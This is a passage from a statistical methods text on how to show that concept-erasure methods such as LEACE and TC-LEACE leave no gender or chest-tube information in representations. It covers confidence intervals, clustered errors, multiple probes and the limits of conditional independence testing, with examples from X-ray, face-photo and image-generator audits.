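A clock cycle is an appealing limit because a processor works in steps of one cycle, so an extra step that happens every time takes at least one cycle. Kario had earlier measured single-cycle differences over a computer's network connection to itself, using a few hundred thousand measurements, which is evidence that an attacker could notice them. Opinions on what can be exploited have varied widely. Dunsche and colleagues cite earlier work that treated any difference below 100 nanoseconds, or 300 cycles on a three-gigahertz processor, as harmless.

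Even a one-cycle limit does not fully settle what can be ignored, because a leak can average less than one cycle. If a secret causes one extra cycle in one run out of ten, the average difference is a tenth of a cycle. Dunsche and colleagues also note that such leaks are possible, because they need not occur in every run and because processor speeds vary. Limiting an interval's width also does not limit its position. If the significance test behaved like an ordinary test on the same average, an interval just under one cycle wide could reach up to about 1.6 cycles and still meet both conditions. Requiring the whole interval to lie within one cycle of zero would prevent this.

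Representations have no obvious equivalent of a clock cycle. Multiplying every coordinate by ten changes the distances between vectors but not the information in them. Computers round each coordinate to a small step, but a difference smaller than a step can survive the rounding. Suppose the steps are 0.01, the values vary by much more than that, and women's values are 0.001 higher on average. About one in ten of the women's values is then rounded to a step higher than it otherwise would be, and an attacker with enough records can detect the shift.

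Measuring the leftover in people is more meaningful, but one person is too small a unit to test. For a release of 1,000 people's vectors, one extra correct guess is a leftover of 0.1 percentage points. Showing that the leftover is below this would take about 1.5 million test examples.

Bits are probably the closest candidate for a common scale across erasers and datasets. A balanced two-way label carries one bit of information, and a probe's answer with a small leftover of $\epsilon$ carries about $2\epsilon^2/\ln 2$ bits about it. At 52% accuracy ($\epsilon = 0.02$), this is 0.00115 bits. Independent answers can carry at most the sum of what each carries, which for 1,000 records is 1.15 bits, more than the whole label. A leftover of 0.4 points lowers this limit to about 0.05 bits. The team still has to decide how much of the bit an attacker may learn and how many records to count. At a margin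 of five points, a single biography reveals at most 0.007 bits through the probe's answer, but about 140 independent records could add up to the full bit.

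## What the confidence interval has to cover

A team can claim absence only if the upper end of its confidence interval lies below the margin it has chosen. The interval calculated earlier for 515 correct answers out of 1,000 accounts only for the random choice of test biographies. It treats the biographies as independent and the probe as fixed. If the biographies come from a few authors, or if the claim concerns more than one probe, that interval can be too narrow, and the eraser may pass when it should not.

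### When the normal approximation fails

That interval came from the normal approximation, also called the Wald interval:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured proportion, $n$ is the number of test examples, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula estimates the standard error from the measured proportion, which goes wrong near 0 and 1. If a classifier gets every answer right, the interval has no width at all, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation in large samples.)

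Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated testing a classifier with a true accuracy of 95% on 20 texts. The 95% confidence interval contained the true accuracy in only 66% of the simulations. Such a classifier gets all 20 texts right about 36% of the time, and the interval then contains only the value 100%.

The Wilson interval contains every true proportion that a test would not reject. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains that this test calculates the standard error from each candidate proportion instead of the measured one. The result is

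$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the true proportion at which a score as low as the observed one, or lower, would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the proportion at which a score as high or higher would occur 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) notes that for almost every true proportion the coverage is above 95%, so the interval is wider than necessary. The extra width makes a false claim of absence less likely.

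| Result | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 75.1% to 99.9% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 0 of 1,500 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.26% | 0% to 0.25% |

For a probe with accuracy near 50% on 1,000 biographies, the three methods agree to within about 0.1 percentage points. The choice of method matters for small groups and for rates near zero.

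AUROC compares pairs of examples, so none of these formulas applies to it. Researchers often use the bootstrap instead. They draw a new test set of the same size from the real one, with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. They calculate the AUROC, repeat this a thousand times or more, and take the 5th and 95th percentiles as a 90% interval. In Anglin's simulation with 20 texts, the bootstrap did as badly as the Wald interval, because resampling 20 correct answers can only produce correct answers. An AUROC near 0.5 is far from a perfect score, but the interval is still unreliable if one group has very few examples.

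### No hits in 1,500 images

Rates near zero are common in tests of image generators. Developers edit these models so that they no longer produce a concept such as nudity, and testers count how often it appears anyway. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, generated 1,500 images with each of several edited versions of the model Stable Diffusion, using prompts that asked for the concept. An automatic detector then flagged the images that contained it. These are the results for nudity, with Clopper–Pearson intervals:

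| Model | Images flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.2% | 86.5% to 89.8% |
| SLD | 85.5% | 83.7% to 87.3% |
| UCE | 16.4% | 14.6% to 18.4% |
| ESD | 9.8% | 8.3% to 11.4% |
| RECE | 1.4% | 0.9% to 2.1% |

SLD steers the model away from nudity while it generates an image, and the other three methods change its weights. RECE was the strongest, but its confidence interval still excludes zero.

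When Zhu tested RECE's removal of golf balls, the detector found none in 1,500 images. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of no hits in $n$ images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which is 0.2% for 1,500 images. This is the one-sided 95% limit that an equivalence test uses. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% on each side, which raises the limit to 0.25%.

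Zhu also used the audit's results to patch the UCE model, and the detector then flagged no nudity in 1,500 new images. The one-sided upper limit on the true rate is still 0.2%, or about 2,000 such images per million. One flagged image would have raised that limit to 0.32%, and showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 images with none flagged.

These intervals account only for random variation in which 1,500 images the model generated. They describe how often the detector flags an image, which differs from how often an image contains nudity. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless images, it will flag about 15 of 1,500 from a perfectly edited model. The detector actually flagged 21 of RECE's images. When Zhu corrected for a plausible range of detector errors, RECE's rate fell to between 0% and 0.45%. The evidence that RECE leaves some nudity is therefore weaker than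 the interval suggests. A tester could measure the detector's false-positive rate, which is the chance level here, on images known to be harmless.

The confidence interval also has to account for the choice of prompts. All 1,500 nudity images for each model came from four explicit prompts. The detector flagged 85.5% of SLD's images from those prompts, but 14.1% of its images from 931 less explicit prompts in a standard benchmark. Generating more images from the same four prompts would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how the model responds to other prompts.

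### 1,000 texts from 50 authors

Texts by the same author cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose the team's 1,000 test texts consist of 20 by each of 50 authors. As with the attacker's vote earlier, related texts provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If the probe's results on any two texts by the same author have a correlation of $\rho$, then with $B$ texts per author the variance of the measured accuracy is $1+\rho(B-1)$ times what it would be with independent texts. Statisticians call this factor the design effect.

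With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is $1+0.1\times 19=2.9$, so the 1,000 texts carry as much information about the probe's accuracy as $1000/2.9\approx 345$ independent texts. For 515 correct answers, the 90% interval widens from 48.9%–54.1% to 47.1%–55.9%, and the eraser fails the test with a five-point margin that it passed when the texts were independent.

Collecting more texts from the same 50 authors would help only a little, because they can never provide more information than $50/0.1=500$ independent texts. An equivalence test with a five-point margin needs about 610 independent texts for 80% power, so the team has to find more authors.

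The team can account for the correlation without estimating $\rho$ separately. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the probe is right about text $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\bar s$ be the average. In large samples, Miller's formula amounts to

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{authors}}\Big(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{author}}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2.$$

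The formula adds up the deviations within each author before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction increase the standard error. Miller applied this formula to a language-model reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. On another reading test, the two standard errors differed by only 10%. The library *evalci* (2026) provides clustered standard errors for such evaluations.

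Anglin simulated what happens when researchers ignore the correlation between texts from the same person. With 5 to 50 people, about 30 texts each and a correlation of roughly 0.11, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors can also be too small when there are few clusters. To correct for this, Anglin replaces the normal distribution's $z$ with the larger value from a t-distribution, whose degrees of freedom are the number of people minus one.

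A bootstrap has to resample authors instead of texts. Anglin compared a version that keeps all of a chosen author's texts with a hierarchical version that also resamples the texts within each author. Both included a small correction for rates near 0 and 1. With 20 authors and about 30 texts each, the simpler version's intervals covered the true value 91.7% of the time and the hierarchical version's 94.7%. With about three texts per author, the simpler version was accurate enough and the hierarchical version's intervals were wider than necessary.

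Each author's texts also have to be either all in the training data or all in the test data. All of an author's texts have the same gender label, so a probe that recognises the author's style can score well without having learned anything about gender in general, and a wider confidence interval would not correct this.

### Retraining the probe and refitting the eraser

Test examples are only one source of variation. The probe would score differently if the team trained it on another sample or from another random start, and the eraser would leave a different leftover if the team fitted it to other biographies. Whether these differences belong in the interval depends on the claim:

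| Claim of absence for | What should vary |
|---|---|
| One trained probe, on vectors from one fitted eraser | Test examples |
| Probes trained in the same way, on vectors from that eraser | Also the probe's training sample, random start, tuning and any choice of layer |
| The erasure method, when other people fit it to their own data | Also the eraser's fitting sample |

If a team releases erased vectors, its confidence interval has to cover differences between probes, because the recipients will train their own. It doesn't have to cover differences between erasers, because the team has already fitted the one it used. A paper that recommends an erasure method needs a wider interval that covers both, because its readers will fit their own erasers.

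With 1,000 balanced biographies, random sampling of the test set gives a probe's score a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Suppose retraining on new samples would change the probe's true accuracy with a standard deviation of one point. A single score would then estimate the training procedure's average accuracy with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.6^2+1^2}\approx 1.9$ points. Averaging over ten retrained probes would cut the training part to about 0.3 points, but if every probe is tested on the same 1,000 biographies, most of the 1.6 remains. An interval based only on the spread between random starts can therefore look very precise while leaving out the largest source of error, the sampling of the test set.

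In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured several of these sources and found that the choice of data, the random start and the choice of training settings all affected results markedly. The ideal procedure repeats the entire process, including the search for settings, which takes a lot of computing. They found that an imperfect procedure using about a fiftieth of the computing came closer to the ideal when it varied more of the sources.

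Nested resampling can include all of these sources:

1. Redraw the people in the eraser's fitting set and refit the eraser. Skip this step if the claim concerns one fitted eraser.
2. Redraw the people in the probe's training set and train a new probe from a new random start, repeating any tuning or choice of layer.
3. Redraw the people in the test set and score the new probe.
4. Repeat these steps several hundred times and measure how much the scores vary.

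The team has to redraw each set separately, or copies of one biography could appear in both the training and test data. Resampling also changes the average score. A redrawn training set contains only about 63% of the original examples, so the probe will usually be slightly weaker. A redrawn fitting set roughly doubles the squared error in LEACE's estimate of the averages, so the eraser leaves more concept information behind. The repetitions therefore estimate the spread of the scores better than their average.

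A team with plenty of data can avoid both distortions by dividing the data into separate blocks, then fitting an eraser, training a probe and testing it within each block. The biography collection is large enough for 20 blocks of almost 20,000 biographies each. Suppose the 20 scores average 51% with a standard deviation of one point, and little of that spread comes from the test sets. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the method's average is then about 51.4%. Someone who fits the eraser only once needs the corresponding limit for a single new eraser and probe, which is about 52.8%.

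The interval also has to come from data not used to fit the eraser. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a linear probe's AUROC was exactly 0.5 on the photographs used to fit LEACE, so resampling them would give an interval of zero width. On new photographs, linear probes had an average AUROC between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model.

Significance tests can also leave out a source of variation, as in the earlier example of Braun's fixed baseline. Braun's correction treats the baseline's error as independent of the variation in the shuffled scores, although both come from overlapping questions. Braun therefore warns that the correction may be too small and suggests nested resampling as an improvement.

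### Why cross-validation folds are not independent

In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three of their four folds. *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) identifies this overlap as the reason the five scores are not independent. A few unusual biographies can therefore affect several probes at once. Errors within a fold are also related, because a single probe produces all the answers.

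Very small correlations matter because there are so many pairs. If the results for any two of 1,000 biographies have a correlation of 0.001, the variance of the average is $1+999\times 0.001$, or about 2, times what it would be for independent results. The interval should then be 41% wider.

*Cross-validation* (2021) cites a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no unbiased estimate of this extra variance can be computed from a single run. The paper's solution is nested cross-validation, which repeats the procedure within many subsamples to estimate how far its results typically fall from the true error. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) derives intervals that become exact as the sample grows, provided the training procedure is stable, meaning that changing one example has little effect on the predictions. Shuffling with refitted probes accounts for the dependence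 when calculating a p-value, but it does not give an interval for the leftover concept information.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* used five folds and kept all of each patient's images in the same fold. To calculate its intervals, the researchers resampled the patients within each test fold 1,000 times without refitting the erasers or attackers. After LEACE, the main X-ray model had an AUROC of 0.771 among images with the same diagnosis, with a 95% interval from 0.744 to 0.797. This interval applies only to the models already trained and omits the uncertainty from training on different patients. That extra uncertainty is unlikely to change the conclusion that information remained, since 0.771 is far above 0.5.

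### Twenty probes

Most teams test several probes or layers, and the right adjustment depends on what they want to show. Suppose the vectors contain no gender information, and a team tests 20 probes at the 5% level. If the probes' errors are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$. The team therefore needs to correct for multiple tests before claiming that any probe found remaining gender information.

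A common choice is Holm's method, which compares the smallest of $k$ p-values with $0.05/k$, the next with $0.05/(k-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* used it for 12 tests on photographs of faces. Four of them tested whether the modified eraser damaged a permitted task less than LEACE did. The correction raised their p-values from 0.014–0.039 to 0.056–0.109, so the researchers did not count that claim as supported.

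A claim that all 20 probes have true accuracies below the margin needs no correction for multiple testing. If the claim is false, at least one probe has a true accuracy at or above the margin. That probe has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test, so the chance that all 20 pass is also at most 5%. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test, and its p-value is the largest of the individual p-values.

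Requiring every probe to pass lowers power. With 1,000 biographies and a five-point margin, a probe with a true accuracy of 50% passes the upper test about 94% of the time. Twenty such probes with independent errors all pass only about 27% of the time, and raising this to 80% takes about 1,500 biographies, or fewer if the probes make similar mistakes. Each extra layer is another chance to fail here, whereas adding layers made it easier to get a null result from a permutation test on the best layer. The team still has an incentive to leave out a strong probe, so it should fix its list of probes in advance.

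By the same reasoning, if the team fixed its probes before seeing the test data, the highest of their one-sided 95% upper limits is also a valid 95% upper limit on the true accuracy of the best probe. In an earlier example, a team scored 1,000 probes on 10,000 biographies, and the highest score was 51%. The bound used there gave a limit of 53.3% because it controlled the error in every score at once. The highest one-sided limit is 51.8%, which is enough for the narrower claim that no probe's true accuracy is above the limit.

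Choosing the best probe by its test score biases that score upward. If 20 probes all have a true accuracy of 50% and make independent errors on 1,000 biographies, the highest score averages about 53%, and it would be wrong to report the extra three points as concept information left after erasure. This bias makes the eraser look worse than it is. The best probe's upper confidence limit would typically be about 55.6%, so a perfect eraser would usually fail a test with a margin of five points above 50%.

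Choosing a low score has the opposite effect, as in the earlier example of stopping after a lucky round. Suppose a team compares 20 erasers, each of which leaves a probe with a true accuracy of 53%. The lowest of the 20 scores averages about 50%, and the confidence interval around that score has an upper limit of about 52.7%, which is below the true accuracy. The team should choose the eraser using validation data instead.

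Too little validation data can also mislead. For each fold, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* used validation images to choose either a logistic regression or a neural network as the attacker. In the X-ray data, each fold had only one to nine validation images with a chest tube but no collapsed lung. As planned for such cases, the researchers chose the attacker by a score that ignored the diagnosis. For two of the three image models, this sometimes selected the weaker logistic regression. The selected attackers had AUROCs of 0.671 and 0.648 after LEACE, while the neural network alone reached 0.723 and 0.731. A team claiming absence could avoid this problem by requiring the absence test to pass with both attackers.

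## Absence overall or absence beyond what a permitted task reveals

The tests so far check whether a representation reveals the concept at all, which is sometimes the wrong thing to test. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* considers a hospital that shares the vectors of its chest X-rays so that others can train models to diagnose a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals invasive treatment. But doctors use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs. Of the paper's X-rays with a collapsed lung, 39% show a tube, compared with 1% of the others. Anyone who learns the diagnosis therefore learns a good deal about whether the patient has a tube, even without the vectors.

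Let $Z$ be the erased representation, $C$ the concept (the tube) and $W$ the label of the permitted task (the diagnosis). The team can choose between two null hypotheses:

$$Z \perp C \qquad \text{or} \qquad Z \perp C \mid W.$$

Overall absence means that the vectors reveal nothing about the tube, while conditional absence means that they reveal nothing about it among X-rays with the same diagnosis.

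Overall absence suits a team that wants the concept itself to stay secret, because a patient loses the same privacy whether a stranger infers the presence of a chest tube directly or through the diagnosis. It also suits the company that wanted similar selection rates for men and women, since any rule based only on vectors independent of gender selects both at the same rate. Conditional absence is a weaker requirement when the permitted label reveals more about the concept. If the permitted task is predicting occupation from biographies, the vectors may still predict gender as accurately as occupation does. If the permitted label were the chest tube itself, even unedited vectors would meet the requirement.

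The case for conditional absence is that recipients are supposed to learn the diagnosis, and the hospital cannot stop them from drawing conclusions from it, but it can control how much more the vectors reveal. Recipients may also already have the diagnoses, for example because the hospital released them as training labels. Overall absence does not protect patients from someone who can combine a diagnosis with a vector.

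### One form without the other

Suppose each representation is a single number, 0 or 1, and 200 patients are divided as in the table. The last two columns show how many patients in each row have the value 1 under two different erasers:

| Patients | Number | Eraser A | Eraser B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| No collapse, tube | 20 | 0 | 0 |
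| No collapse, no tube | 80 | 0 | 30 |
| **All with a tube** | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| **All without a tube** | 100 | 20 | 50 |

Eraser A keeps only the diagnosis. All patients with the same diagnosis have the same value, so conditional absence holds. Overall absence fails, because the value 1 is four times as common among patients with a tube as among those without one. With eraser B, half of the patients with a tube and half of those without one have the value 1, so overall absence holds. Conditional absence fails, because a patient with a collapsed lung and a value of 0 is certain to have a tube.

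Eraser B also makes the diagnosis harder to read. All the untreated collapsed lungs have the value 1, but only 50 of the 80 treated ones do. Some such cost is unavoidable. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of collapsed lungs among patients with a tube and $\pi_0$ the share among those without. If conditional absence holds, then for any value $z$ of the representation,

$$P(z \mid C=1) - P(z \mid C=0) = (\pi_1-\pi_0)\big(P(z \mid W=1) - P(z \mid W=0)\big).$$

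Overall absence requires the left side to be zero. In the X-ray data, $\pi_1-\pi_0$ is about $0.88-0.11=0.77$, so the other factor on the right must be zero, meaning the vectors contain no information about the diagnosis. Useful vectors therefore cannot have both forms of absence when a binary task label and a binary concept are associated. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves this and a matching result for linear predictors.

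An eraser aimed at overall absence can create a conditional leak. Suppose one coordinate averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for other patients, whether or not they have a tube. If 88% of patients with a tube and 11% of those without one have a collapsed lung, the coordinate averages 0.88 and 0.11 in the two groups. Subtracting 0.77 from every patient with a tube makes these averages equal, but among patients with a collapsed lung, those with a tube now average 0.23 and those without one still average 1. The paper tested a published method that subtracts average differences in this way. For vectors from the image model RAD-DINO, a neural network's AUROC for detecting the tube among X-rays with the same diagnosis rose from 0.877 before erasure to 0.944 after it. For vectors from BiomedCLIP, it rose from 0.803 to 0.946.

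### Shuffling within each diagnosis

Shuffling the tube labels across all patients tests the wrong hypothesis here. With eraser A, a probe that answers "tube" whenever it sees a 1 is 80% accurate on the real labels and about 50% accurate on shuffled ones. The test would report a leak, even though the vectors reveal nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis does. Ai and Niu (2026), in *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation*, explain that such a shuffle breaks the link between the concept and the task label as well as the link being tested.

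A test of conditional absence has to preserve that link:

1. Fit the eraser on separate data, as before.
2. Train a probe for the tube on the erased vectors, with the diagnosis as an extra input.
3. On held-out X-rays, calculate the AUROC separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung, then average the two.
4. Shuffle the tube labels among the collapsed lungs, and separately among the others. Retrain the probe and score it again.
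5. Repeat step 4 and calculate the p-value as for an ordinary permutation test.

If $n_{w1}$ and $n_{w0}$ are the numbers of test X-rays with diagnosis $w$ that do and do not show a tube, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* averages the within-group scores as

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{cond}} = \frac{\sum_w n_{w1}n_{w0}\,\text{AUROC}_w}{\sum_w n_{w1}n_{w0}}.$$

The weights are the numbers of pairs of X-rays that share a diagnosis but differ in whether a tube is present. A probe that uses only the diagnosis gives both X-rays in each pair the same score, so its conditional AUROC is 0.5. For eraser B, the best conditional AUROC is 0.69, and the overall AUROC is 0.5.

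The average can hide a leak if one group's AUROC is above 0.5 and the other's is below it, just as the accuracies for nurses and surgeons cancelled earlier. This can easily happen with a linear probe, which has to use the same direction in both groups even if the diagnosis is one of its inputs. A neural network can learn to reverse the direction for one group. The team should therefore check each group's AUROC and claim conditional absence only if every group passes its own equivalence test.

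### 170 X-rays with a tube and no collapsed lung

Requiring every group to pass makes the rarest combination of labels decisive. The table gives the smallest AUROC margin above 0.5 with which a perfect eraser would pass a test of the upper limit 80% of the time. It assumes that the X-rays are independent and that all of them serve as test data at some point:

| X-rays | With a tube | Without a tube | Smallest margin |
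|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,423 | 17,814 | 0.020 |
| Collapsed lung | 1,253 | 1,943 | 0.026 |
| No collapsed lung | 170 | 15,871 | 0.055 |

The collection can support a fairly strict claim of overall absence but a much weaker one for patients without a collapsed lung. Reducing the last margin to 0.020 would take about 1,400 X-rays that show a tube but no collapsed lung, roughly eight times as many as the collection has, and adding X-rays without a tube would barely help.

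The 34 X-rays of this rare kind in each test set still determine more than half of the conditional AUROC, because each one forms a pair with about 3,170 others. A team could restrict its claim to patients with a collapsed lung, for whom there are enough examples of both kinds, but the claim would then not cover other patients.

The shortage affects erasers as well as tests. TC-LEACE, the modified version of LEACE from *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, makes the average vectors with and without a tube equal within each diagnosis. For patients without a collapsed lung, it must estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 images with a tube. On new patients in that group, a linear attacker had an AUROC of 0.651 after TC-LEACE and 0.608 after ordinary LEACE. Among patients with a collapsed lung, TC-LEACE did slightly better, with 0.594 against 0.604. The average AUROC across the two groups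 would not have shown that the problem was confined to patients without a collapsed lung.

### What the two audits found

The researchers compared an overall audit, in which the attacker sees only the vectors, with a conditional one, in which the attacker also knows the diagnosis. In both, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network on patients whom the eraser had not seen. These are the AUROCs for the tube with RAD-DINO, which its developers trained on chest X-rays, together with a linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis:

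| Vectors | Tube, overall | Tube, same diagnosis | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.934 | 0.870 | 0.907 |
| LEACE | 0.804 | 0.771 | 0.731 |
| TC-LEACE | 0.857 | 0.767 | 0.865 |

TC-LEACE leaks more than LEACE in the overall audit. Within diagnoses, the two leak about equally. The extra overall leakage is therefore consistent with what the diagnosis, the permitted task, reveals about the concept. Linear classifiers predict the diagnosis far better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. A neural network predicts it about equally well after either, with AUROCs of 0.903 after TC-LEACE and 0.897 after LEACE.

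Comparing the overall audit with the diagnosis alone is one way to allow for the permitted task, but it can miss a conditional leak. Using the diagnosis as the score gives an AUROC for the tube of $0.5+0.77/2$, or about 0.886. If the vectors revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis, no attack could exceed this in the long run, so a clearly higher value would prove a conditional leak. After LEACE, the overall attack reaches only 0.804, but the conditional AUROC of 0.771 shows a substantial leak. Only about 20% of the pairs behind the overall AUROC have the same diagnosis, so an attack can do badly on the other 80% and still separate patients within each diagnosis.

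The gap between the two audits after LEACE was 0.033 for RAD-DINO (95% interval 0.013 to 0.054), 0.096 for DINOv2 and 0.168 for BiomedCLIP. The last two gaps are partly due to the selection problem described earlier, which sometimes gave the conditional audit the weaker attacker. They would have been about 0.04 and 0.09 if the neural network had been the conditional attacker every time.

Some of the conditional leakage could come from applying LEACE to new patients, for whom its guarantee holds only approximately. The researchers therefore also fitted the eraser to the same vectors it would release, so that overall linear guardedness held exactly. For RAD-DINO, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still had AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two groups, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 when TC-LEACE was fitted in the same way. A neural network still had a conditional AUROC of 0.655 after TC-LEACE,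 so neither eraser achieved full conditional absence.

The researchers used photographs of faces to test whether the association explains the gap. Each photograph has 40 binary labels, such as smiling or high cheekbones, and the researchers used one label as the permitted task and another as the concept. They chose 100 pairs in advance and kept the 85 that had at least 100 photographs of every combination of the two labels in each test set. Across four image models, the average conditional AUROC after LEACE ranged from 0.860 to 0.900, and LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage.

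The two audits nearly agreed on these data. The gap averaged about 0.003 across all pairs and 0.008 to 0.010 in the third of pairs with the strongest association. When the task and the concept are almost unrelated, the choice between the two forms of absence makes little difference, and linear erasure's weakness against neural networks matters much more. The X-rays are the only case in the paper with both a strong association and a truly sensitive concept, so it is unclear how often a gap as large as the one found there occurs.

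### When no two examples share a label

The diagnosis has two values, so each group is large enough to shuffle. If the permitted task were instead to measure how far the lung has collapsed, on a continuous scale, no two X-rays would have exactly the same severity. Each group would then contain only one X-ray, with nothing to shuffle.

Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no cleverer test can fully solve this problem. If the conditioning variable is continuous and a test keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5% for every conditionally independent distribution, then its power is at most 5% against every alternative. It detects even a glaring leak no more often than a test that ignores the data and rejects at random one time in twenty. The idea of the proof is to hide the concept inside the task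 label:

1. Take any situation in which the vectors reveal the tube beyond what severity does.
2. Alter each severity in a very distant decimal place, so that the digits there record whether the patient has a tube.
3. The change is so small that the test rejects almost as often as before. (For tests that react to tiny changes, the full proof considers many possible encodings and shows that at least one works.)
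4. Given the exact altered severity, the tube is already known and the vectors add nothing. The altered situation satisfies the null hypothesis, so a valid test rejects at most 5% of the time, and the same limit applies to the original situation.

Testing for ordinary independence has no such obstacle, because shuffling the concept labels is always valid. A team can therefore show without assumptions that concept information is present, but not that it is absent. If the task label is continuous, showing that the concept information goes beyond what the task reveals also requires assumptions.

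The theorem does not apply to discrete task labels. Sutherland proves that if the label takes a finite or countable number of values, there are tests that limit false positives at every sample size and eventually detect any conditional dependence. Such tests therefore exist for the 28 occupations in the biographies. In practice, an occupation with only one gender in the sample contributes no information, and if a label has thousands of values, most groups may have the same problem.

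A natural response is to accept a weaker guarantee on false positives. Many common tests guarantee only that, for each distribution satisfying the null hypothesis, the false-positive rate eventually falls to 5%, without giving a sample size that works for all of them. Sutherland shows that, given enough data, such tests can have more than 5% power against every alternative and almost certainly detect any dependence above a chosen size. But Sutherland also shows that for every such test there are dependent distributions against which its long-run power stays arbitrarily close to 5%.

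Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* for tests whose results depend on only finitely many decimal places. If the conditioning variable is continuous, no such test can reliably distinguish conditional independence from dependence without further assumptions, even with unlimited data.

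### Assumptions that make testing possible

The strongest useful assumption is that the team knows the exact probability of a tube at every severity, though hospitals rarely do. With those probabilities, the team can redraw the tube labels instead of shuffling them, and the test is valid at any sample size.

Boeken and colleagues prove that a reliable test exists under the weaker assumption that either the probability of a tube or the distribution of the vectors changes with severity no faster than a known rate. This assumption rules out cases where the presence of a tube is encoded in distant decimal places. Their proof does not always give a practical test.

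Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, study a practical version. The team sorts the X-rays by severity, puts neighbours into small bins and shuffles the tube labels within each bin. Bins of two can be enough. For pairs, the false-positive rate exceeds its nominal level by at most

$$4\sum_k a_k b_k,$$

where $a_k$ is the difference in the probability of a tube between the two severities in pair $k$, and $b_k$ is the total variation distance between the corresponding distributions of vectors (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event). With 500 pairs and both quantities equal to 0.01, the excess is at most 0.2, so a nominal 5% test could reject up to 25% of the time. If $a_k$ were 0.001, the excess would be at most 0.02.

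This bound can be uninformative for representations, because useful vectors are meant to reveal the severity. If they reveal it almost perfectly, every $b_k$ is close to 1. Suppose the probability of a tube also rises steadily from 10% to 60% across the range. The differences within pairs then add up to about 0.25 however many X-rays there are, and the bound allows an excess of 1, which guarantees nothing. For scores that add up over bins, Chen and colleagues have another bound that can still shrink as the sample grows.

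Shah and Peters replace smoothness with good prediction. Let $c_i$ be 1 if X-ray $i$ shows a tube and 0 otherwise, and let $s_i$ be the score a separately trained probe gives it. The team predicts both from severity and multiplies what is left:

$$R_i = \big(c_i-\hat f(w_i)\big)\big(s_i-\hat g(w_i)\big), \qquad T = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar R}{\text{sd}(R)}.$$

If the vectors add nothing, $T$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution, provided the product of the two predictions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$. This condition fails if, for example, both predictions are always 0.1 too low. $\bar R$ then averages 0.01 even when there is no leak. If $R$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, this shifts $T$ by 0.6 with 1,000 X-rays and by 2 with 10,000, and the test on the larger sample gives a false alarm about half the time.

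Such errors seem to be the main practical difficulty. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a widely used kernel test could be made valid at every sample size if the exact predictions were known, and traces the test's frequent false positives to errors in estimating those predictions. Ai and Niu improve the calibration of covariance tests in small samples. They shuffle one variable across the whole sample, refit its prediction after each shuffle and divide every score by its estimated standard deviation. With these changes, the invalid shuffle described earlier becomes valid as the sample grows, if the predictions meet certain conditions.

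For a claim of absence, a false alarm is less harmful than a missed leak. A test based on $T$ can also miss a leak, because it detects only an average relationship. If a high probe score points towards a tube in mild cases and away from one in severe cases, the products can cancel, as within-group AUROCs can. He and colleagues show that the kernel test can detect such patterns if the team chooses a suitable measure of similarity between severities, but choosing that measure to increase power can also increase false positives.
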